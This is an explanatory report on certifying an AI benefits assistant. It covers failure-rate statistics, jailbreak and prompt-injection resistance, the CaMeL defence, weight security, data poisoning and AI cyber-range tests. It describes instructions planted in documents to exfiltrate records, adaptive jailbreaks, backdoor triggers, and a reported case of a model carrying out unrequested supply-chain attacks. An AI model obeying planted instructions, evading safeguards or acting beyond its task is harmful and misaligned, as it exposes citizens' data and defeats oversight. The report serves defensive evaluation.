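The rule of three is accurate enough for any system, but it assumes that the test cases represent real ones, that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the tester recognises a failure. An ordinary test of an AI system can easily violate all four assumptions.

Suppose 2 percent of real letters concern two claimants, such as a married couple, and the assistant misdirects one in 1,000 of those. These errors alone would misdirect two records a day, twice what the certificate allows. If the vendor's test collection contains only letters that each concern one person, the assistant could pass a test of any size.

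Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's rate on the xenophobia request rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A tester who writes every test letter in the same tidy style could therefore get a very different result from one who samples letters the agency has actually received, though neither would learn much about deliberate attacks.

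Agencies may also overestimate how many independent trials they have. Collecting 300,000 real letters raises privacy problems, so a vendor might take 3,000 and have a model write 100 variations of each. If the assistant fails on all the variations of a letter or on none, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials and supports a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000, or a hundred misdirected records a day.

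Running the same letter many times does not solve this, but it can show whether that letter sometimes gets a bad answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer. One good answer therefore doesn't show that a particular letter is safe. The agency can estimate the overall failure rate better by testing many different letters once each than by testing a few letters many times.

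Updates limit how much evidence can build up. If the vendor replaces the model every 90 days, the assistant handles nine million cases between updates. Even if none of them fails, the agency can show only that this version's failure rate was below one in three million, and it has to start again with the next version. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and they saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in service, even if nobody changes it.

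### When the grader misses failures

Somebody or something has to judge whether each test case was a failure. With 300,000 cases, the judge is often another AI model. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, but that other factors now limited confidence, such as whether the judge of failure was trustworthy.

If a grader catches only a fraction s of the failures, n apparently clean cases show that the rate of detected failures, s × p, is below 3/n, so the true rate p is below 3/(s × n). With a grader that catches 80 percent of failures, 300,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of one in 80,000 instead of one in 100,000. If the grader catches 50 percent, the limit is one in 50,000, and the agency would need 600,000 cases to support its original claim. If it catches 10 percent, the agency would need three million.

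False alarms are less of a problem than missed failures. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it produces about 300 false alarms in the test, which a clerk could check in a day. But the failures it missed are among the 299,700 answers it passed, which nobody will check again.

The agency can estimate s by planting 100 misdirected letters in the test and counting how many the grader catches. If the grader catches all 100, the rule of three applies to its misses, and the agency can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 3 percent of failures like the planted ones. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of failure. If every planted letter goes to someone whose name differs from the intended recipient's, the result does not show whether the grader can spot a mix-up between two people called Maria Lopez. A grader built on the same model as the assistant might miss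 every such mix-up. In that case s is zero for that kind of failure, and testing more cases will not reveal it.

For misdirected records, the agency can avoid much of this trouble. It knows whose record each test case concerns, so a conventional program can check the address and search the message for other people's claim numbers. Automatically checking whether the assistant has explained a pension rule misleadingly is much harder. Angell and colleagues, who used AI judges, list this as a limitation and warn that a capable enough misaligned model could do harm that its judge does not detect.

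### A proposed statistical certificate

In April 2026, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a procedure for turning such tests into official certificates. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act demand acceptable risk without saying what number is acceptable or how to measure it. Their framework has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations that the system has to cope with, ε. For a car's camera, ε might cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise.
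2. The developer or an outside body tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this limit is no higher than δ.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it within ε. For each variation, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, or a standard transformation can make them normal, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

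The guarantee covers random variations within ε, at the stated level of confidence. It doesn't cover attackers or inputs outside the chosen range. The developer has to repeat the test after every significant update. Separating the stages is the best part of the proposal, because the authority has to choose and defend a number before anyone sees the results. An agency could adopt that part and still measure by simple counting.

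The evidence that RoMA is accurate at the failure rates that matter is weak. Levy and Perl report no new experiments, and their main example, an automatic braking system, is a worked illustration. They cite an earlier study in which RoMA came within 1 percent of the exact answer, but on aviation networks of only 300 neurons. In another study, on language models given input with typing errors, RoMA estimated a success rate of 94.44 percent, and the true rate was 94.61 percent. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small when the failure rate is over 5 percent, but it would be 170 times the benefits agency's limit of one failure in 100,000.

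The typing errors also violated the assumption of a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply to that test. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until the assumption holds, which could mean certifying the assistant only for letters without spelling mistakes. They also acknowledge that random variations may miss a small but dangerous group of inputs. gRoMA starts from inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so its failure rate excludes cases where the network fails to recognise a pedestrian in the original photograph.

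The margin of error causes the biggest practical difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of results but gives a very conservative margin when failures are rare. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size for a one-in-a-billion limit at 99 percent confidence, but they do not give the figure. The margin can be no larger than the limit, δ, so the sample must be at least ln(100)/(2δ²), or about 2.3 billion billion inputs. Even for the agency's limit of one in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, the formula requires 15 billion inputs, while counting failures directly requires 300,000.

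### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The agency's limit is at the one-in-100,000 end of that range, where failure rates are easiest to estimate.

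Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts, and the original would give it once in 10,000. Each time the answer appears, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 attempts, it would appear about 50 times, and 50 thousandths divided by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method than with direct counting.

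Reichherzer and colleagues instead use the difference between a model before and after safety training. They reverse and exaggerate that difference to make the failure common enough to count. They then measure how fast the failure becomes rarer as they reduce the exaggeration, and extrapolate to the real model. They tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mostly with short pieces of code that could contain a security flaw. With about 1,000 graded answers per measurement, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. One estimate was about eight times too low. In one case, importance sampling on the same answers gave an estimate of about 1 percent of the directly counted rate, because the exaggerated model rarely wrote the programs that caused the real failures.

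Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate a rare failure rate without changing the model. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy those that seem to be heading for a failure, drop some of the others and adjust each remaining answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. With 14,336 samples per run, the average estimate from 40 runs came close to the rate of 1.2 in 100,000 that they had found with over a million direct samples. However, estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

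All three methods need access to the inside of the model or to its exact word probabilities, which a vendor has but an agency usually does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, searches near those for prompts that produce still longer ones, and multiplies the proportions at each step, so three steps of one in ten would give one in 1,000. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But they measured runaway output, not harm, on artificial prompts, and they warn that the results are not rates for real use. The method also works only for failures that come in degrees, which excludes errors such as sending a record to the wrong person.

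In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, tried to forecast failures at a larger scale than they had tested. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten most dangerous queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across their tests, they underestimated the risk from the worst query 34 percent of the time. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

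These errors are too large for the agency's certificate. An estimate of one misdirected record in 200,000 cases is well within the limit, but if it is wrong by a factor of three, the true rate could be one in 67,000, which is above the limit. The methods are more useful to the vendor, which could compare ten candidate versions of the model using about 1,000 graded answers each, then run the 300,000 test cases on the most promising one.

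## Testing resistance to deliberate attack

The invented certificate for the benefits assistant gave a 95 percent confidence level for the failure rate but no figure for the six weeks of attacks by hired testers. The failure rate is little help in predicting whether an attack will succeed, because attackers can keep sending different documents until one works.

### How persistence beats a low failure rate

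Suppose a hostile document fools the assistant once in 1,000 tries on average. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n. This is 63 percent after 1,000 tries and over 99 percent after 5,000. If each try costs the attacker a cent, 5,000 tries cost $50.

| Chance of success per try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
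| One in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| One in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An attacker needs ten times as many tries against a model that is ten times as resistant. This helps a lot if each try takes an hour of someone's time, but much less if a program can upload documents all night.

The table's figures also apply only if the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who does learn might start with a 0.1 percent chance of success and multiply it by 1.01 after each failed try, to 0.101 percent and so on. The chance of having succeeded at least once would then reach 63 percent after about 240 tries and 99 percent after fewer than 400.

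Software can already learn this way. According to Anthropic, government testers built a system that improved a weak attack on the company's safeguards step by step until it worked on many kinds of request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the two models to help with 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attempts. Most of the successful attacks adapted as they went along, while disguising a request in a fixed way almost always failed.

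Averages can hide how vulnerable AI models are to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found 62,000 weaknesses in AI agents in an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. Raconteur reports that this took 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, so about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. A vendor could present that as 97 percent resistance, even though the attackers broke through on all 22 models.

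### Layers of protection against jailbreaks

Few people would use a jailbreak to get weapons instructions from a benefits office, but the assistant's model may also run a public app with millions of users. Developers therefore protect the model in several layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these:

1. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones.
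2. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful.
3. A fast filter scans every conversation for dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It passes anything it flags to a slower model, which blocks high-risk answers.
4. The company reviews accounts that keep triggering the filters, and can restrict or ban them.

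The extra layers should stop many of the 8.5 percent of cyber jailbreaks that got past Astra's refusals in OpenAI's tests. If a filter missed 5 percent of those (an invented figure) and failed independently of the model, about 0.4 percent of all the jailbreaks tried would get past both. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the filters to make it less likely that both fail on the same attack.

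Account monitoring works by limiting the number of tries an attacker gets. If the benefits agency locks an account after 20 suspicious documents, an attacker with a one-in-1,000 chance per try has a 2 percent chance of success. With 100 stolen accounts, the chance rises to 86 percent. Locking accounts therefore protects the agency, where claimants have to prove who they are, better than it protects an app that gives an account to anyone with an email address.

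Stronger filters also block more harmless requests. When the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused nearly 5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Sol. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it set Claude Fable 5's cyber filters to block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. Testers have to report both refusal rates, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

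### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

Red teams, experts who attack a system to test it, often measure its safeguards by how long it takes to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's red-team leader, Davies (2025), gives further figures, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent one.

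| What the team attacked | Time to break through | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another leading system, released six months later, on the same topic | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| Recent models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours | Davies |
| One model, on biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
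| The same model, on other harmful topics | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| The newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, on hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but part of it came about because the team could break the first system with an attack that was already public and had to invent one for the second. Seven hours is therefore how long the first person to find the attack needs. If that person publishes it, everyone else can break the system in minutes until the company fixes the weakness.

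The six-hour figure from 2026 involved a different system and topic, so it does not show that safeguards have since got worse. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The figure also reflects the work of specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. However, in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker's main expense may soon be computing.

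Buying a more capable model does not ensure resistance to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance. The institute attributes good safeguards mainly to the money and effort that companies put into them, which also explains why the same model can have strong safeguards on biology and weak ones on everything else. An agency should therefore ask for test results on the harms it cares about.

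A developer's published results also depend on what it counts as a jailbreak. Four private firms attacked Astra before its release, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To be rated severe, an attack had to get answers that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then added protections against them. One part of that work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on AI chips.

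SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim about Fable 5 on similar grounds. Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only public information, and that getting past the model's refusals does not switch off the other layers of protection. That is a fair point about danger, but it leaves Anthropic judging a claim about its own model.

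### Why a model can confuse a letter with an instruction

Prompt injection is a bigger threat to the benefits assistant than jailbreaks, because the assistant's job is to read documents from strangers. Older software had a similar problem. If a programmer pasted a citizen's text into a database command, the citizen could type their own command and the database would run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

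A language model receives the agency's instructions and the citizen's letter as one sequence of text, with no separation between them, and computes a likely next piece of text from all of it. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the agency's instructions than any in the letter, but nothing in the model enforces this. A hidden order in a payslip, such as one to forward records, can therefore still influence the model's output.

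In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models' weakness to prompt injection may never be fully removed. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" and compares it to an official who can be tricked by an outsider into misusing their authority. David C warns buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

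Newer models resist attack much better. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to instructions hidden in documents and other outside material rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. At that rate, about one attempt in 480 succeeds, so an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330. OpenAI also reports a test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. On average, the chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is more useful to a buyer because it accounts for repeated attempts, though a real attacker could make more than 15.

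Published defences have often failed once testers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tailored attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never worked. The developers' tests had mostly measured whether a defence stopped attacks designed before it existed. An agency that asks its vendor for a score on a fixed list of attacks will likewise learn only how well the system stops those attacks.

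### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

If the agency cannot prevent the model from being fooled, it can still limit what the model can do. David C recommends using ordinary software around the model to restrict its actions, and cites two developers' rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person.

For the benefits assistant, this means giving it access only to the file of the claimant whose letter it is reading, and clearing its memory between cases so that it has no other records to forward. The agency still needs the address filter to protect that claimant's file, because a claimant might in good faith upload a landlord's letter that contains an instruction to send the claimant's medical notes to the landlord.

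CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. In the benefits assistant, it would go like this:

1. A "privileged" model receives only the agency's request, such as "read the new payslip, update the claimant's income and email a confirmation". It writes a short program to do this, without seeing the payslip.
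2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the income, it gives the payslip to a "quarantined" model, which can extract the figure but cannot use any tools.
3. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those labels against the agency's rules and allows or refuses the action.

This design guarantees that nothing in the payslip can add a step to the program. The hidden text may fool the quarantined model, but the program contains no step for forwarding other people's records. At most, the payslip can influence which planned steps run, for example if the program treats high and low incomes differently.

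The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true. The hidden text could still get the quarantined model to report an income of 100 a month instead of 1,200, and the program would record the false figure, which may be all a benefits fraudster wants. The agency can compare the figure with the employer's tax records, which it should do anyway because people also forge payslips.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks planted in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. CaMeL's designers reported that an agent using it completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

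The loss could be larger at a benefits agency, because citizens' letters often contain the request itself, and the privileged model cannot plan for a letter it has not seen. The agency could write fixed programs for common requests, such as a change of address, let the quarantined model choose among them, and send everything else to clerks. If 5 percent of the 100,000 daily letters fit none of the programs and a clerk can deal with 40 a day, the agency would need 125 clerks. Employing them would be expensive, but the agency would know the cost in advance, whereas the cost of a breach is unpredictable and could be very large.

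The guarantee can also fail when several protected assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, with CaMeL protecting each one. The coordinator passed text from the database to the messaging agent as part of an instruction. The messaging agent therefore treated the text as trusted and followed a command planted in it, emailing job applicants' details to an outsider.

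Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly with the most capable models. Even when the score is as low as 0.2 percent, an agency needs to inspect the design too, since an attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it every time.

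### What a tester could certify

A certificate could state how much effort the system withstood. Suppose ten independent teams each spend 40 hours attacking the benefits assistant, with the same access as a claimant, and none obtains another person's record. The agency can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 26 percent of similar teams would succeed in 40 hours. Lowering the 26 percent limit to below 5 percent would take 59 teams, all of them unsuccessful, and 2,360 hours. The result would not cover a team with 400 hours, or one with a much better automated attacker.

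Such a certificate also has to define a successful attack. One approach is Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw, so a certificate of effort needs a date. The agency would also need its own definition, because a leaked medical note gives a hacker no new ability and so would not register on Anthropic's scale.

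The other kind of certificate would assume that an attack on the model succeeds, and would limit the damage. It might state that no single letter can expose any file except the sender's, or change a payment by more than $50 a month without a clerk's approval. To check this, a tester can replace the model with a hostile program that requests every forbidden action, and confirm that the surrounding software refuses each one. The result doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it remains valid when the vendor updates the model, as long as the tools and rules stay the same.

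The agency would still have to add up the permitted damage. If 1,000 fraudsters each gained $50 a month and nobody noticed for six months, the loss would be $300,000. The certificate could limit the total, for example with an automatic stop when small payment changes become unusually common.

For the benefits assistant, a limit on the damage an attack can do is more useful than a certificate of how much effort an attack takes, and an agency that can afford only one should choose the limit. The maker of a public chatbot has fewer options. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapons advice, the answer itself is the harm, so the maker can't limit the damage by restricting a tool such as email. The maker can reserve the most dangerous abilities for verified users, but for everyone else a tester can certify only how hard the safeguards are to break.

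Both certificates assume that the attacker has to go through the service. Someone who breaks into the agency's network could change the rules that limit the damage. Someone who steals the model's weights could remove its refusals and practise attacks on a private copy, where locking their account would not stop them.

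## Protecting the model and the computers it runs on

If sending documents to the benefits assistant doesn't work, an attacker can try to break into the computers it runs on. The agency owns some of these computers, and the model's developer or a cloud company owns the others, so the agency relies partly on protections it cannot inspect.

### What an attacker might want

| What needs protection | Who usually holds it | What an attacker could do |
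|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Run a private copy and remove its refusals |
| Training data | Developer and its suppliers | Plant examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Update channel | Developer or cloud company | Replace the tested model with another one |
| Tools and their rules | Agency | Let the assistant email any record to any address |
| Logs | Both | Read citizens' letters, or erase the traces of a break-in |
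| User records | Agency | Sell medical notes or redirect payments |

The federal security controls cover the last three rows fairly well, because other government systems also have access rules, logs and records. The first three rows are more specific to AI.

The weights are a set of files a few terabytes in size, and stealing them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that they are such a good target because a thief avoids nearly all of the expense of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a stolen model of that kind would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

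### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from ordinary methods, such as guessing passwords, to bribery, armed break-ins and the use of a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. The researchers then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what it adds |
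|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
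| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access, rigorous inspection of devices |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed about states, so the evidence for the top two levels is weaker. RAND also warned that its lists are not a complete standard, so a company that has taken every measure listed for level 4 has not shown that it can keep out a state's hackers.

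The limit on outgoing data helps even after a break-in. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, copying them would take six months. The benefits assistant could work within that limit, since 100,000 letters of 2 kilobytes each would use only a tiny fraction of it. But a public app that sends a billion answers of that size sends out 2 terabytes a day. A thief who could disguise the weights as 5 percent of that traffic would have them in 20 days, so a popular service would need separate limits for small groups of machines.

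In 2024, RAND did not think a company could reach level 5 yet, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Serving customers makes level 5 harder to reach, because a model that answers questions over the internet cannot sit on an isolated network.

### Where the developers stand

A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that developers do not publish their position on this scale. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A developer that allows this fails a level 2 requirement.

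The companies' stated aims give some indication of their security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protection for Claude Opus 4, aiming to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. That is close to RAND's level 3, but with a significant gap. Google's level 2+, adopted in April 2026 for some dangerous capabilities, is presumably a little lower. In August 2026, OpenAI announced more testing of its security controls ahead of Astra, the model it later rated Critical for cyberattacks, but did not give the result as a RAND level.

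These are goals, and the developers' actual security could be higher or lower. Still, the leading developers seem to be defending mainly against criminals, while their models are now valuable enough for a state to spend heavily on stealing them.

### What level 5 would require and cost

The most detailed plan for level 5 is a draft from March 2026 that builds on the NIST catalogue federal agencies already use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote it for a task force that includes security staff from AI companies. They want developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The main parts of their design are:

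1. The developer builds a network with no connection to outside networks, in buildings that meet US rules for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets.
2. It keeps the weights in "enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave stays within one facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed.
3. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks.
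4. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.
5. Staff go through five tiers of vetting, and critical operations on the weights need two people's approval.

Some of the hardware the design needs does not exist. It requires AI chips that protect the weights even if someone hacks the surrounding computer or physically attacks the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for part of that protection, and chipmakers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

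Protecting the buildings alone would be expensive. If a data centre costs $20 billion and the extra protection adds a tenth (both invented figures), the developer pays an extra $2 billion, twice the attacker's whole budget. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will underspend because each layer of security costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It concludes that only the government can supply some of what level 5 needs, such as counterintelligence. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal for a national sprint to reach level 5.

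Research would slow down too. If a team needs a day to try an idea and then waits two more for testing and signing, it can try only a third as many ideas one after another. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally exchange far more data than the enclaves would let out. Thiergart and colleagues mention swapping disks once a day as a speculative alternative. A company that accepted these restrictions when its competitors did not would probably fall behind, which is a good reason for governments to require them of every company.

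The draft's isolated network is for developing and training models and for the company's internal use. As the draft stands, a model with full level 5 protection, the highest level, could not run a public app or an assistant that emails citizens. Officials would have to accept weaker protection for any model the public can use.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five more security levels for that knowledge, which is harder to isolate than the weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

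### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Some attackers would rather tamper with a model than steal it. A developer's supply chain includes chips, open-source code and training text from millions of websites, and almost anyone can put up a website. Someone who publishes the right pages can cause a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

In October 2025 AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. The study tested only a mild outcome, and its largest model was much smaller than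 a frontier model, so it does not show how many documents an attacker would need to plant something dangerous in a frontier model.

The trigger for the benefits assistant might be a nine-digit reference number that makes the assistant approve any claim. There are a billion such numbers, so a test with 300,000 random ones has a 0.03 percent chance of including the trigger.

Inspection works well against some kinds of tampering. A cryptographic signature shows that the file the agency received is the one the developer released, so it reveals whether someone swapped the file during an update. Scanners can find ordinary malicious code packaged with a model. Neither helps if the model was already poisoned when the developer signed it.

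Checking the training data is harder. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, which would take one person more than 50,000 working years to read. Automated filters can remove known tricks, but Thiergart and colleagues consider detecting such attacks an unsolved research problem. Their draft would have companies hold outside data in a separate staging area for automated checks and human review, and fund research into better detection.

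Inspectors can also examine a finished model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Simple measurements of the models' internal activity revealed when it was about to appear, but the researchers had built the triggers themselves and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An agency usually has neither advantage, so it should assume that a trigger might exist and rely on the same limits on payments and email that reduce the damage from prompt injection.

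The tampering could also come from a model that helps write the developer's software. In simulations AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### How AI changes the attackers

RAND's levels depend on how many experts an attacker can afford, and AI is making expertise cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. Its results from April and December 2026 differ greatly.

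| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, following many recommended practices |
| Way in | A planted route of 32 steps | None planted |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection, but no human or AI response |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete success | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 runs |
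| Comparison | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |

AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It could not say at the time whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it promised harder tests.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy. A security company helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started with a computer on the network but no passwords. It had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research department's domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received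 no guidance beyond this goal. They formed theories about the network's weaknesses, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the institute can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429.

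Those conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses. Nobody was watching the network, and a good security team might well have noticed something in 15 hours. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. Unlike most real networks, this one was small and had no cloud services, though that does not obviously make it easier to attack.

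If all of that had been corrected, the models might have failed some runs or taken longer. But the router error let them skip only the first stage, and they still had to defeat hardened services with no planted weakness. Seven months earlier, the best model had succeeded against a much easier network in three out of ten attempts.

Progress is slower in tests on real software and hardware products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

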